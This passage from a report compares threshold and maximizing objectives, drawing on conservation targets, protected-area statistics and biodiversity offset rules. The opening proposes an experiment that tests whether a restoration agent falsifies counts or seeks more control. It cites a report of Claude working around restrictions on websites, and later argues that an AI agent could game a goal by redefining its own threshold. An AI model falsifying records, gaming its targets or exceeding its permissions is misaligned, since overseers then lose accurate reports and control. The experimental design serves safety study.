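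| Bring the index to at least 110 | The agent does less harm if ordinary restoration usually reaches 110, but perhaps nearly as much if it rarely does |
| Keep each listed species between 80 and 150 | No listed species collapses, but the agent suppresses natural variation |
| Any of these, without altering records or evicting anyone | The agent avoids the named violations but may find others |

The agent would need more freedom than a reserve-planning program has. It should be able to restore habitat, but also to feed birds artificially, edit the survey database, ask for a larger budget and hand work to other programs. Otherwise, a safe result might only show that the agent could do nothing dangerous. A finite task does not by itself keep an agent within limits. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude took unintended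 actions on real websites, mostly by working around restrictions.

The researchers would also need a measure of the wetland's health that is hidden from the agent and covers the orchids and insects the index omits. They could then record how healthy the wetland became under each goal, what the agent did after reaching its target, and how often it falsified a count or sought more control.

Experiments should test both an easy and a hard threshold, because a model's incentive to cheat depends on how likely it is to reach the threshold through ordinary restoration. Testing only an easy one would make thresholds look safer than they are for ambitious goals like those of the Kunming-Montreal framework.

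Each goal would need several phrasings, because changing only the wording raised one model's breaks from 2 to 20. Researchers should hide the agent's past actions in some runs so that they can tell maximizing from repetition. They would also need many more runs than *BioBlue* used, about 430 for each goal, to distinguish reliably between an agent that falsifies records in 5 per cent of runs and one that does so in 10 per cent.

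## What happened when governments worked to area targets

Unlike reserve-planning programs, governments can change the terms of their task, because they decide which places count towards an area target, what protection means and what to report. Their record since 2010 is the best available evidence of the shortcuts people take when a target combines an easily checked number with conditions that are harder to check.

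### Aichi Target 11

Aichi Target 11 called on governments to conserve 17 per cent of land and 10 per cent of the sea by 2020. Like Target 3 today, it also required the areas to be effectively and fairly managed, connected to one another and representative of the full range of ecosystems, with priority given to the places that matter most for biodiversity.

Governments nearly reached the 17 per cent target for land and fell short at sea. The *Protected Planet Report 2020*, by the UN Environment Programme and the IUCN, counted 16.64 per cent of land and 7.74 per cent of the sea, and predicted that late data would take land coverage past 17 per cent. Most of the growth was at sea, where coverage rose from 2.9 to 7.5 per cent, according to *Area-based conservation in the twenty-first century* (2020) by Sean Maxwell and colleagues. Protected land grew by only 2.3 percentage points over the decade,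 according to Immerzeel, Kok and colleagues in *From global ambition to national commitments* (2026), a report by the Dutch environmental assessment agency.

Governments did worse on the conditions. According to the 2020 report, a third of key biodiversity areas (sites identified by scientists as globally important for species or ecosystems) had no protection, and only 7.84 per cent of land was both protected and connected. Countries had reported checks on management for about 18 per cent of their protected land. *Global Biodiversity Outlook 5* (2020), the Convention's final assessment, rated the target as partially achieved. That was a relatively good result, since governments fully achieved none of the 20 Aichi targets and partially achieved only six.

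Megan Barnes and colleagues had warned of this in *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy* (2018). They accepted that the target had spurred governments to expand their reserves, but saw little evidence that biodiversity had gained, and argued that a focus on area risked making things worse. If a minister must add 1,000 square kilometres by December, and desert costs a fiftieth as much as lowland forest, protecting desert meets the target for far less money. The CAPTAIN planning agent also chose cheaper land when its reward was area.

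Their paper is an argument about incentives, and the Aichi record alone can't prove it, because nobody knows how much area governments would have protected without the target, or whether they would have managed that area better.

### Cheap and remote places

There is good evidence that governments tend to protect land that few people want. In *High and Far* (2009), Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff compared protected areas in 147 countries with the rest of each country's land. In most countries, the protected areas were higher, steeper and further from roads and cities. The bias was stronger for areas with stricter protection.

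This habit is older than the Aichi targets, and international commitments to favour important places didn't end it. In *Bias in protected-area location and its effects on long-term aspirations of biodiversity conventions* (2018), Oscar Venter and colleagues examined the growth of protected land between 2004 and 2014. The new areas, like the old ones, avoided good farmland and did not favour places with many threatened species. They brought 85 threatened vertebrate species under protection for the first time. Governments could have covered 2,553 for the same money, or 3,086 with the same area.

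Caitlin Kuempel and colleagues found a similar bias at sea in *Quantifying biases in marine-protected-area placement relative to abatable threats* (2019). They looked at threats that a marine reserve can stop, such as fishing. Regions with high levels of these threats had about 59 per cent less protection than random placement would have given them, while regions with low levels had 6.3 times as much strict protection.

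A remote reserve can still be worthwhile, because it is cheaper to protect a forest before a road reaches it than afterwards, and some threats spread to new areas. But the reserve counts towards the area target immediately, while its benefit depends on whether a threat arrives.

### Comparing like with like

Location bias also makes protection look more effective than it is. Suppose a mountain reserve loses 1 per cent of its forest in a decade while the whole country loses 10 per cent. The reserve seems to have prevented a loss of 9 percentage points. But if equally steep and remote unprotected mountains lost 2 per cent, the reserve prevented a loss of only 1 point.

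Researchers correct for this by comparing each protected place with similar unprotected places. Joppa and Pfaff did so in *Global protected area impacts* (2011), again for 147 countries. Protection reduced the clearing of natural land in 75 per cent of the countries, but matching cut the estimated benefit by half or more in about 80 per cent. Protection also achieved less on steep land far from roads and cities, so the cheapest land to add to the total tends to be where protection achieves least.

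Later comparisons give mixed results, partly because they measure different things. Jonas Geldmann and colleagues (2019) found that, on average, 12,315 protected areas had not slowed the growth of human pressures such as farming and night-time lights over 15 years. Justin Nowakowski and colleagues (2023) compared 2,239 populations of land vertebrates in *Protected areas slow declines unevenly across the tetrapod tree of life*. Populations typically shrank even inside protected areas, but by 0.4 per cent a year, compared with 1.8 per cent at similar sites outside. Over 20 years, those rates amount to losses of about 8 and 30 per cent.

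Management seems to matter as much as legal status. Hannah Wauchope and colleagues (2022) compared 27,055 waterbird populations before and after their sites gained protection, and also compared them with populations at similar unprotected sites. Protection had mixed effects, but populations were more likely to benefit at sites managed for waterbirds. In Ecuador's Amazon, indigenous territories without formal conservation contracts kept their forest in as good condition as official protected areas did, according to Mongabay's *Indigenous territories maintain Amazon forest just as well as protected areas* (2026). A count of officially protected land can therefore include places where protection does little and omit places that people already look after well.

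Comparisons without matching need more caution. The *30x30 Global Assessment 2026* (2026) by Campaign for Nature, which advocates the target, cites a study of more than 160,000 protected areas on land. Between 2003 and 2019, 73 per cent of them lost habitat, and the stricter reserves lost less. That may be because strict rules work, but Joppa and Pfaff found that stricter reserves also tend to be in more remote places, where less land would have been cleared anyway.

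### The 2026 global review

The GBF kept the Aichi design of a numerical target with conditions attached, but raised the number. At COP17 in Yerevan, governments based their review on a UN report, *State of Biodiversity Action*.

A July version, the CBD Secretariat's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026), drew on national reports from 129 Parties, full national strategies from 89 and 3,693 national targets from 162. By the October launch, over 70 per cent of Parties had submitted reports, according to the CBD Secretariat's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026). According to the July summary, it is too early to detect any effect of the framework on biodiversity.

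The summary includes a scorecard with four measures for each of the 23 targets. For Target 3 they are as follows.

| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage by national targets | 48% | Share of Parties whose own targets deal, at least to some extent, with half or more of Target 3's elements |
| Self-assessment | 50% | Share of related national targets that governments rate as on track or achieved |
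| Indicators | 25% | Average score of the indicators linked to Target 3 |
| Data | 65% | Share of Parties that reported at least some figures |

None of these percentages is the share of land or sea under conservation, though readers could easily mistake them for it beside a 30 per cent target.

Governments rate their progress on Target 3 more highly than on any other target, yet only Target 4, on species, has a lower indicator score. Both results can be true because governments assess themselves against their own national targets, so a country that aims for 12 per cent and reaches it can report success. The same freedom would be worrying in an AI agent, which could appear to meet a global goal by setting itself an easy share of it.

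The scorecard also gives each target an overall score from 0 to 1, and Target 3 gets 0.38. All 23 published scores fit the same rule. The first two measures are each marked 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the result is in the bottom, middle or top third of the range across all targets. Multiplying the two marks and averaging the product with the indicator score gives the overall score. For Target 3, the marks are 0.5 and 1, and averaging their product with the indicator score of 0.25 gives 0.375, which rounds to 0.38.

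Cut-offs like these can exaggerate tiny differences. Target 1, on spatial planning, has 47 per cent for coverage and 49 per cent for self-assessment, each one point below Target 3. But 47 is just inside the bottom third, so its mark is 0, which makes the product 0 and the overall score 0.25. One more percentage point of coverage would have doubled the overall score to 0.50. Anyone who wanted to raise the scores with little effort would concentrate on results just below a cut-off.

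The Dutch agency's report is more useful to people who write objectives. Immerzeel and colleagues used a language model to help analyse 2,208 national targets from 140 Parties, and found that governments paid much more attention to ecological conditions than to human ones such as fair governance. An average of 17 per cent of countries listed rights-based approaches or customary rules among their policy tools for GBF targets whose text mentions indigenous peoples, compared with 3 per cent for targets where only the framework's general considerations mention them.

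Some of that gap may be due to subject matter, since the targets that mention indigenous peoples concern land and wild species, where their rights are most obviously at stake. Still, the gap suggests that people tend to overlook a side constraint when it is in a separate part of the document.

### How much land and sea counts today

The official database gives precise totals, but other reasonable ways of counting give very different ones.

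| What counts | Share of land | Share of sea |
|---|---|---|
| Formal protected areas | 17.36% | 9.81% |
| Formal protected areas and recorded OECMs | 18.45% | 10.03% |
| The same, plus conservation land missing from the database | About 26.8% | No estimate |
| Only areas with full or high protection | No estimate | About 3.5% |
| Recorded areas in national waters, as a share of those waters | Does not apply | About 24% |

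The first two rows give the August 2026 figures from the official database, Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas*. Campaign for Nature puts the land figure slightly higher, at about 20 per cent. The Convention's 2022 press release gave a marine figure of 10 per cent, but recorded coverage was still 8.6 per cent in 2024 and passed 10 per cent only in the spring of 2026, as Hutchins (2026) reports in *10% of the ocean now protected*.

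Together for the Ocean's *The Ocean Protection Gap Report 2026* (2026) gives the figure of 3.5 per cent, counting only fully and highly protected areas as effective. This test is stricter than Target 3, which allows sustainable fishing, so a well-run fishing ground could meet the target but fail the test. But many of the areas that fail still allow destructive practices such as bottom trawling, in which boats drag heavy nets along the seabed. About 33 per cent of mangroves are in marine areas that count as protected, but only 0.3 per cent have full or high protection. The share of the ocean that meets Target 3's conditions is therefore probably between 3.5 and 10 per cent, though nobody yet knows the exact figure.

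The last row uses the same report's figures for national waters, which make up 39 per cent of the ocean. Governments have recorded about 24 per cent of these waters as protected or conserved, but only about 2 per cent of the high seas. They have not settled whether the sea target covers only national waters or the whole ocean. The world is 6 percentage points short of the target if it covers only national waters, and 20 points short if it covers the whole ocean.

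The quality of protection has improved in some respects. Mongabay's *Glimmers of promise for 30x30 goal* (2024) reported that 8.52 per cent of land was both protected and connected, slightly more than in 2020, although a third of key biodiversity areas still had no protection. The average protection of these areas has nearly doubled in 25 years, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Life on land*. The average is now 52 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for land in general, according to the online figures in Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Assessment*.

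That comparison is evidence against the most pessimistic view, that governments protect only worthless land. But scientists often draw the boundaries of a key biodiversity area to follow an existing park, which weakens that evidence. Other measures are less encouraging. Campaign for Nature reports that only 13 per cent of grasslands are protected, that 14 per cent of threatened species have enough protected habitat, and that fewer than 7 per cent of sites have any reported assessment of how well their management works. In tropical countries, more than 61.5 million hectares of protected land overlap with areas that governments have marked out for oil and gas, according to Eco-Business' *Mining and extraction threaten global 30x30 target*. Companies may never drill in most of this land, but the overlap makes its protection less secure.

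### Forecasts for 2030

Forecasts for 2030 seem to disagree. Together for the Ocean's *New analysis finds protecting 30% of the planet by 2030* (2026) reports that Campaign for Nature and its partners estimated existing commitments would bring coverage to about 27 per cent of land and 12 per cent of the ocean. Reuters' *Countries still way behind on UN biodiversity targets, shows research* (2026) gives 26 and 13 per cent for the same assessment, and Immerzeel and colleagues calculated 27.5 per cent for land. These figures are close, but ESG Post's *World missing 22 of 23 global nature targets for 2030*, describing a draft of the UN report, gives roughly 23 per cent for land and sea.

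The draft's 23 per cent must come from different pledges or a different method, because the other two figures do not combine to give it. The ocean covers about 71 per cent of the planet, so 27 per cent of land and 12 per cent of the sea come to about 16 per cent of the planet. If only national waters counted, the combined share would be about 27 per cent. The separate figures for land and sea are more useful because Target 3 sets a minimum for each.

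All these forecasts assume that governments will do what they have promised. To reach 27.5 per cent of land, they would have to add about 9 percentage points in a little over four years, but they have added less than 3 since 2020. If that pace continues, the official land total will be 20 or 21 per cent in 2030.

At sea, by contrast, Together for the Ocean projects that coverage will reach 12 to 15 per cent if recent growth continues, which is at least as much as governments have pledged. Only about half of coastal countries have a dated, numerical target for the sea, so the total pledged leaves out reserves that the others may create. Both the trend and the pledges would leave coverage far below 30 per cent.

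### Recognizing land and relabelling it

Finding land that people already conserve may be quicker than conserving more. A study in *Nature* in October 2026, led by scientists at the University of Kent's Durrell Institute of Conservation and Ecology, examined records from 25 countries and territories for conservation land that the official database omits. Indigenous communities, private owners and local organizations manage much of it. With this land included, 26.8 per cent of the world's land has some form of conservation management (Neves, *Mundo está mais perto da meta de proteger 30% das terras*, 2026), compared with 18.5 per cent officially (FIU News, *Nearly 27% of Earth's land is managed for conservation*, 2026).

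The recount adds about 11 million square kilometres, which would close more than 70 per cent of the remaining gap on land without changing how any land is managed. Cornwall (2026), in *We're way closer to protecting 30% of the planet than we knew*, mentions sacred sites and reserves around water sources among the overlooked land. Much of the added land is in the wrong places to meet Target 3's other conditions. Even after the recount, 51 of the 173 ecological regions in the study had less than 10 per cent of their land under conservation.

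This kind of recognition can be honest, since leaving out places that already qualify as OECMs understates the conservation that indigenous and local people do. An inventory of the nine Amazon countries found more conserved land than the global databases contain, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Novel approach tracking conservation reveals more areas may be conserved*. Recognition may also help communities defend their land against mining or logging.

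But even an honest recount changes how much more land governments must conserve to meet the target. When they adopted 30x30, they thought they were 13 percentage points short on land. If the real gap was only a few points, because people were already conserving the rest without it being recorded, then reaching 30 per cent requires far less new conservation than the negotiators expected. Governments could respond by raising the target or by reporting newly conserved land separately from newly recorded land, but neither happens automatically under a fixed threshold.

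Relabelling, by contrast, makes a place look like an addition or an improvement when it is neither. Researchers tracking changes in official records found hundreds of cases in which formal protected areas had become "conserved areas", the database's name for OECMs, without clear records or reasons. These made up about 42 per cent of all conserved areas, according to Monash University's *Alarm bells ring as scientists uncover major flaws*. Moving a site from one list to the other doesn't raise the combined total, so it brings the 30 per cent target no closer. But it makes the newer category seem to be growing, and it could weaken a site's legal protection without anyone noticing.

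A government can raise its combined total by counting places that never had protection and may not deserve to be called protected. In 2017, as the deadline for a marine target approached, Canada began to count areas that it had closed to certain kinds of fishing. Some of the closures were new, and closing a seabed to trawlers is useful, so Canada was not merely relabelling existing areas. But regulators had allowed companies to look for oil in one of the areas, which was therefore protected from only one of its threats. In 2019 the government said it would stop counting any part of these areas where companies extracted oil or gas.

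In England, by contrast, the government tightened the rules for what counts as protected land. In 2020 the British government said that about 26 per cent of England's land was already protected, and promised to add another 4 per cent to reach the 30 per cent target. Most of the protected land was in national parks and Areas of Outstanding Natural Beauty, which were chosen largely for their scenery and include a great deal of ordinary farmland. In 2024 a new government confirmed stricter criteria, which count land only if it has long-term protection and is managed in a way that benefits nature. It estimated that about 7 per cent of England qualified. The gap to the target grew from 4 percentage points to 23, although no reserve had closed.

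Denmark may face a similar correction. Pedersen, Petersen and colleagues note in *Identifying conservation gaps* that sites in the European Union's Natura 2000 network currently count towards 30x30 by default. They warn that without proper assessments, official statistics could substantially overestimate progress.

In England, the body that had to meet the target also decided what counted towards it, and it chose a definition that made the target harder to meet. Elections, a parliamentary inquiry and pressure from conservation groups probably contributed to that choice. An AI agent that controlled its own definitions would have no comparable reason to choose a stricter one unless its objective rewarded accuracy as well as reaching 30 per cent.

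Formal criteria reduce this problem but don't remove it. *The contribution of other effective area-based conservation measures* examined three countries that have tried OECMs extensively. OECMs in South Africa were a better match than those in Colombia and the Philippines for the places that earlier scientific planning had identified as important. In all three countries, OECMs did not tend to cover the land that connects habitats across a region.

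### Falling short and going too far

Governments have often fallen short of area targets, but protection has sometimes exceeded them. More than 50 countries and territories already protect at least 30 per cent of their land, and 23 have passed 30 per cent at sea, according to Campaign for Nature. Some did so for reasons unrelated to 30x30, such as tourism or having large, sparsely populated areas. Watson (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of the World Conservation Strategy After 45 Years*, finds that protected areas worldwide now cover far more than the 1980 strategy envisaged. People repeatedly raised the target over that period, so this growth doesn't show what governments do after reaching a fixed one.

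In theory, an agent with a threshold goal might stop protecting some land once the total is safely above the target or the deadline has passed. Rachel Golden Kroner and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, recorded 3,749 legal changes in 73 countries since 1892 that shrank protected areas, abolished them or relaxed their rules. The changes removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres. But many of the changes were made for mines, roads and farms, and no one has shown that countries above a target are more likely to make such changes.

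Countries can also harm people for conservation when no target requires it. In June 2022 Tanzania, which already protected more than a third of its land, marked out about 1,500 square kilometres near Loliondo as a game reserve. The land belonged to Maasai herders by custom, and police fired on those who protested. Six months later, governments wrote respect for indigenous rights into Target 3. With a cap on the percentage of land protected, Tanzania would have had no conservation reason to create the reserve, but a cap would not have affected its other motives, which included revenue from hunting and tourism. A firm rule against evictions would have protected the herders more directly.

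Governments working to area targets did nothing like the takeovers and endless checking that most worry AI theorists. This is only weak evidence that such behaviour is unlikely, because governments had little reason to try it. They face no penalty for missing the target, have many other uses for their money, and answer to voters, landowners and neighbours who can stop them. An agent that cared only about reaching 30 per cent would lack most of these restraints.

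The evidence on gaming applies more directly to AI. Governments chose cheap land, counted weakly protected areas toward their targets and neglected the conditions that were hardest to measure. They did this under mild pressure, and it took no unusual intelligence. A capable AI agent under stronger pressure would probably find the same shortcuts and others.

Those faults don't show that a threshold is worse than maximization. A government told to protect as much area as possible would have the same reason to choose deserts over farmland, and it would never reach a point where it could stop. Both goals use area as a proxy for living nature, and neither works well without independent checks on what happens inside the protected areas.

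## What net gain rules and nature-positive pledges have delivered

A hectare counts the same toward an area target whether it holds rare orchids or bare soil. Net gain rules require developers to more than replace the habitat they destroy. These rules take habitat quality into account and apply to one project at a time. At least 37 countries have laws that require or enable offsets for some kinds of damage, according to *Biodiversity offsets, their effectiveness, and their role in a Nature-Positive future* by Maron, von Hase and colleagues. The objective looks safely bounded because each developer has a fixed percentage gain to reach and no reason to exceed it.

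### England's 10 per cent rule

Since early 2024 most developers in England have had to deliver a gain in biodiversity of at least 10 per cent and maintain it for 30 years. They measure it in "biodiversity units", using scores from Defra's *The Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2024). (Defra is the government's environment department.) For existing habitat,

units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

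Distinctiveness reflects how rare and species-rich a habitat type is, and runs from 0 for sealed ground to 8 for the most threatened types. Condition usually runs from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). Strategic significance can add as much as 15 per cent where the work fits a local plan for nature. New habitat may fail, takes years to mature and can be far from the damage, so the formula also multiplies its units by factors for difficulty, time and distance. The distance factor is 1 within the same district or natural landscape area, 0.75 in a neighbouring one and 0.5 beyond that.

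Suppose a builder buys 10 hectares of ordinary grassland in moderate condition. Strategic significance is 1 throughout, and the difficulty and time factors for new grassland multiply to 0.8.

| Habitat | Hectares | Distinctiveness | Condition | Difficulty and time | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: ordinary grassland | 10 | 2 | 2 | Not applied | 40 |
| After: houses and roads | 6 | 0 | None | Not applied | 0 |
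| After: flower-rich grassland | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 | 38.4 |
| After: units bought from a local farm | Off-site | | | | 5.6 |
| Total after | | | | | 44 |

The project passes with a gain of exactly 10 per cent, although houses and roads now cover six of the ten hectares. To get credit for 5.6 units, the builder would have to buy about 7.5 if the farm were in a neighbouring district, or 11.2 if it were further away.

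Some rules limit these exchanges. A developer who destroys a habitat of high distinctiveness must replace it with the same type. Hedgerows and watercourses each have their own 10 per cent requirement, so a gain in one can't make up for a loss in the other. Ancient woodland and other irreplaceable habitats are excluded from the calculation, and developers who damage them must agree separate compensation. But the like-for-like rules apply only until the developer has replaced what was lost. The extra 10 per cent can come from the cheapest habitat in the same class of unit.

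The guide calls the units a proxy for biodiversity. Cicely Marshall and colleagues tested that proxy in *England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity* (2024). They found that higher scores went with richer plant life but did not predict bird or butterfly diversity. The builder's increase from 40 to 44 units may therefore not benefit butterflies.

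### The choice of baseline

English developers measure net gain against a site's state before the project, while many offset schemes elsewhere measure it against a forecast of the site's state without the project. For a site of 100 units, a 10 per cent net gain would require 110 units under the English method. If the site were forecast to fall to 80 units without the project, the forecast method would require only 88. If the developer's consultant predicted a fall to 60, 66 units would be enough.

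Anyone who writes the forecast can therefore make the target easier without doing anything for nature. *Perverse incentives risk undermining biodiversity offset policies* (Gordon, Bull and colleagues, 2015) lists this among four incentives that could arise even under a well-designed policy. People who benefit from offsets have a reason to entrench the decline in the baseline or make it worse. Governments may cut back other conservation work, because protecting a forest they would have protected anyway earns no credit. Volunteers may stop giving their time, and the public may come to believe that nature is gaining when an offset can at most balance a loss. Gordon and colleagues proposed tying baselines to measured trends. They did not think the incentives were a reason to abandon offsetting, according to the British Ecological Society's *Biodiversity offsetting*.

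Australian offset policies have assumed much faster declines than those measured. In *Locking in loss* (2015), Martine Maron and colleagues calculated the decline that each policy implicitly assumed. The steepest was 4.2 per cent a year, and on average the assumed declines were more than five times as steep as recent losses of woody vegetation. At 4.2 per cent a year, 100 hectares of forest would shrink to 42 in 20 years, so protecting them would earn credit for saving 58. If the true rate were a fifth of that, protection would save only about 16.

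A project can achieve "no net loss" while biodiversity steadily declines, even if the forecast it is measured against is accurate. *Stop misuse of biodiversity offsets* (2015), by Maron and colleagues, gives the example of a mining company in Madagascar that promised to offset the 1,665 hectares of rare coastal forest its mine would destroy. The company measured no net loss against a background loss of 0.9 per cent a year. At that rate, a forest loses more than a third of its area in 50 years.

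Researchers at the University of Oxford argue that "nature positive" should be defined as an absolute recovery, not a recovery relative to a forecast of continued decline. This is right for the global goal, which compares nature in 2030 with nature in 2020, but an absolute baseline for each project does not secure an absolute gain for a country. Suppose a country loses 50 units of habitat a year, 10 of them to regulated developments. Even if the developers create 11 units in return, the country still loses 39. Simmonds (2021) makes the related point that no net loss from projects cannot by itself produce the increases that the Kunming-Montreal framework calls for.

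Fixed baselines also undervalue protecting threatened habitat. If the baseline is today's habitat, only new or improved habitat earns credit, so someone who saves a forest from certain clearance earns none. This may steer money away from the most urgent work, but it also prevents anyone from earning units by exaggerating a threat.

A fixed baseline still depends on a survey. If the builder's ecologist scored the original grassland as poor instead of moderate, the baseline would fall from 40 units to 20 and the requirement from 44 to 22. The new grassland would then exceed the requirement by 16.4 units, and the builder would not need the farm. A landowner could get the same result by letting the grassland deteriorate before the survey. English law partly blocks this by allowing planners to use a site's earlier condition if someone has deliberately degraded the site since January 2020. Where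 someone has felled a wood and left no evidence of its type, the developer must compensate as if it had been of high distinctiveness, so there is no advantage in destroying the evidence.

### What offsets have achieved

The broadest evidence on results comes from zu Ermgassen, Baker and colleagues (2019), who screened 15,715 articles for *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under "no net loss" policies* and found only 32 studies, from five countries, that reported observed outcomes. These studies reported that about a third of the policies and individual offsets achieved no net loss, mostly in wetlands. None of the four studies of forests showed success, although about two-thirds of the world's offsets are in forests. Most of the studies relied on crude area-based measures, so some of the reported successes may not be real. The studies also covered only about 2 per cent of the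 known area of offsets, and the rest may not have performed the same way.

Researchers most often credited success to a high multiplier, meaning an offset much larger than the area destroyed. But a multiplier can't help if the offset adds nothing. In one Florida river basin, the offsets covered 11,123 hectares, almost eight times the 1,412 hectares damaged. The scheme still resulted in a net loss of area because the offsets mainly protected habitat that already existed.

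New South Wales had the same problem on a larger scale. Over ten years the state approved the clearing of 21,928 hectares of native vegetation and set aside 83,459 hectares as offsets. Philip Gibbons and colleagues estimated in *Outcomes from 10 years of biodiversity offsetting* (2018) that the area of vegetation would take 146 years to recover. Most of the offsets were credited with preventing losses, but the state had overestimated how fast those losses would otherwise occur. The predicted gain in habitat quality also depended on exchanging features that are hard to restore, such as mature trees, for easier ones, such as seedlings.

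The review by Maron and colleagues reports little or no additional gain from such offsets in New South Wales and neighbouring Victoria. Offsets designed to restore vegetation on sparsely vegetated land did better. In California, some reserves that developers paid for may even have prevented improvements that would otherwise have happened.

Protecting existing habitat can work where the threat is real. *On track to achieve no net loss of forest at Madagascar's biggest mine* (2022), by Katie Devenish and colleagues, compared another mine's offset forests with similar unprotected forests. It estimated that protection had already prevented deforestation equal to 79 per cent of what the mine had cleared. This is better evidence than a developer's own forecast, because the researchers estimated the baseline afterwards from what happened in the unprotected forests. The gain is still only relative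 to the forest loss estimated without protection, and local people lost access to land as a result.

Failures are also easier to detect in offsets than in most conservation work. Maron and colleagues point out that other approaches rarely have such explicit numerical objectives, so their failures attract less attention. A low success rate for offsets therefore doesn't show that money spent without a target would have achieved more.

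Governments can hide a failure by counting an offset twice. A copper mine in Panama was expected to destroy about 5,900 hectares of forest, and the company agreed to help fund two existing national parks and a new protected area. Maron and colleagues noted in 2015 that the government could also count the parks toward its international area target without declaring the forest lost to the mine. They wanted governments to report protected areas funded by offsets separately, alongside the losses they were meant to offset.

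### Promised habitat in England

England's rule avoids the forecasting problem, but its results depend on habitat that developers promise to create later. In *Exploring the ecological outcomes of mandatory biodiversity net gain using evidence from early-adopter jurisdictions in England* (2021), Sophus zu Ermgassen and colleagues collected assessments from six councils that had adopted the rule before it became compulsory. The developers' plans reduced the area of non-urban habitat by 34 per cent and promised smaller areas of better habitat in exchange, as in the grassland example. About 95 per cent of the units were to come from land within or next to the developments, where councils had little capacity to enforce the promises.

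In a follow-up, *Achieving biodiversity net gain by addressing governance gaps underpinning ecological compensation policies* (2024), Emily Rampling and colleagues estimated that 27 per cent of promised units might bring no real increase in biodiversity because of weak enforcement. If that share of the builder's 44 units never appeared, the site would end with about 32, 20 per cent fewer than it started with.

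A check of finished estates suggests that the concern is justified. For *Lost Nature* (2024), published by the campaign group Wild Justice, Kiera Chapman and colleagues at the University of Sheffield visited 42 housing developments with nearly 6,000 homes. They found 53 per cent of the ecological features that developers had promised, and only 34 per cent when they excluded newly planted trees. The estates received planning permission before the 10 per cent rule became compulsory, so the report is evidence about planning enforcement and doesn't test the rule itself. Habitat created under the compulsory rule is at most a few years old, and much of it will take longer to reach its promised condition.

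Most of the available evidence for the compulsory period concerns plans. Bristol Tree Forum's *Small sites, big losses* (2026) analysed 305 sites from 59 planning authorities.

| Site size | Number of sites | Units before | Planned units on-site | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 hectares or less | 151 | 48.79 | 48.67 | −0.25% |
| More than 0.2 hectares | 154 | 506.88 | 512.82 | +1.17% |
| All sites | 305 | 555.67 | 561.49 | +1.05% |

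The sites were not a random sample, and the forum campaigns for trees. But developers planned to deliver little of the gain where they were building. A 10 per cent gain on all 305 sites would be about 56 units, and the plans provide about 6 of those on-site. If every project met the rule, the other 50 would have to come from land elsewhere, and local residents who lost a meadow might see no gain.

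### Exemptions and ceilings

A government can also weaken a net gain rule by changing which projects it covers. Defra's July announcement, *Biodiversity Net Gain* (2026), set out changes that took effect on 6 August. Sites of 0.2 hectares or less and temporary developments of up to five years are now exempt unless the work harms a habitat on the official priority list. Small projects above the size limit may buy gains elsewhere without first trying to deliver them on-site. The government also ended a separate exemption for people who build their own homes.

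In its October Budget, the UK government announced another exemption, for housing on previously developed land of up to 1.5 hectares, according to the RSPB's *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026). The RSPB, a bird conservation charity, objects that such land can be rich in wildlife. A former oil refinery site at Canvey Wick, for example, has 3,200 species.

The rule has expanded for large projects. Developers of nationally significant infrastructure, such as large power stations, must deliver a 10 per cent gain if they apply for consent on or after 2 November 2026, according to Defra's guidance for those projects, *Biodiversity net gain* (2026).

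Defra defends the small-site exemption by arguing that larger developments have the greatest impact. The Bristol figures partly support this, since small sites made up half of the sample but held only 9 per cent of its units. But small sites suffer more by other measures. Where developers recorded habitat on them, tree canopy covered 20.5 per cent of the land, compared with 6.3 per cent on larger sites. Ordinary trees are not on the priority list.

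The cut-off also gives developers an incentive to stay under it. A developer with 0.21 hectares can avoid the requirement by drawing the site boundary slightly smaller. Commenting on Defra's July announcement, one person asked whether an applicant could withdraw a proposal and resubmit it after 6 August to qualify. Another asked whether a developer who already had permission could apply again for the same project. Defra advised both to speak to their local planning authority.

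The RSPB reports that about 86 per cent of planning applications in the rule's first year claimed an exemption. More than half of all cases used the one for projects that affect almost no habitat, which developers declare for themselves. The charity says that developers widely abuse it. These figures alone don't prove this, because they count applications rather than land, and many applications really are for minor works. But with so many exemptions, the average gain across projects covered by the rule would be a poor guide to development as a whole.

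In August 2026 the government's national planning policy directed councils not to require gains above 10 per cent in their local plans. After a legal challenge from a rewilding charity, ministers clarified that councils still have powers to seek more, according to the Lifescape Project's *Lifescape secures significant clarifications from the Government*. The legal wording, "at least 10 per cent", leaves open whether to go further, as does "at least 30 per cent" in Target 3, and the government briefly treated the minimum as a maximum.

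Australia has been moving from no net loss to net gain. New South Wales passed a law in 2024 to shift its offset scheme towards "net positive" outcomes. In November 2025 the federal parliament approved reforms that require projects harming nationally protected species and ecosystems to deliver a net gain. The reforms also let developers pay into a government restoration fund instead of arranging their own offsets. The payment settles the developer's obligation immediately, but restoring the habitat may take decades, so the fund bears the risk of failure. The new requirement also has the earlier problem with baselines. A net gain of any size can still leave less nature than before if the rules let developers count losses they claim to have prevented.

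### Company pledges

Companies that promise to be "nature positive" choose their own targets and baselines. In *Using conservation science to advance corporate biodiversity accountability* (2019), Prue Addison and colleagues read the reports of 100 of the world's largest companies. They found that 49 mentioned biodiversity and 31 made clear commitments, but only 5 made commitments that were specific, measurable and tied to a date. In 2022, the consultancy McKinsey found that 83 per cent of the 500 largest companies had climate targets, while 5 per cent had quantified targets for biodiversity. Both reviews predate many of the current pledges, but Marco Lambertini, who convenes the Nature Positive Initiative, still wrote in April 2026 that many companies struggle to track their real impact.

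A company can also drop a voluntary target that becomes inconvenient. Rio Tinto, whose subsidiary runs the coastal mine in Madagascar, pledged in 2004 to have a "net positive impact" on biodiversity and abandoned that goal in 2016.

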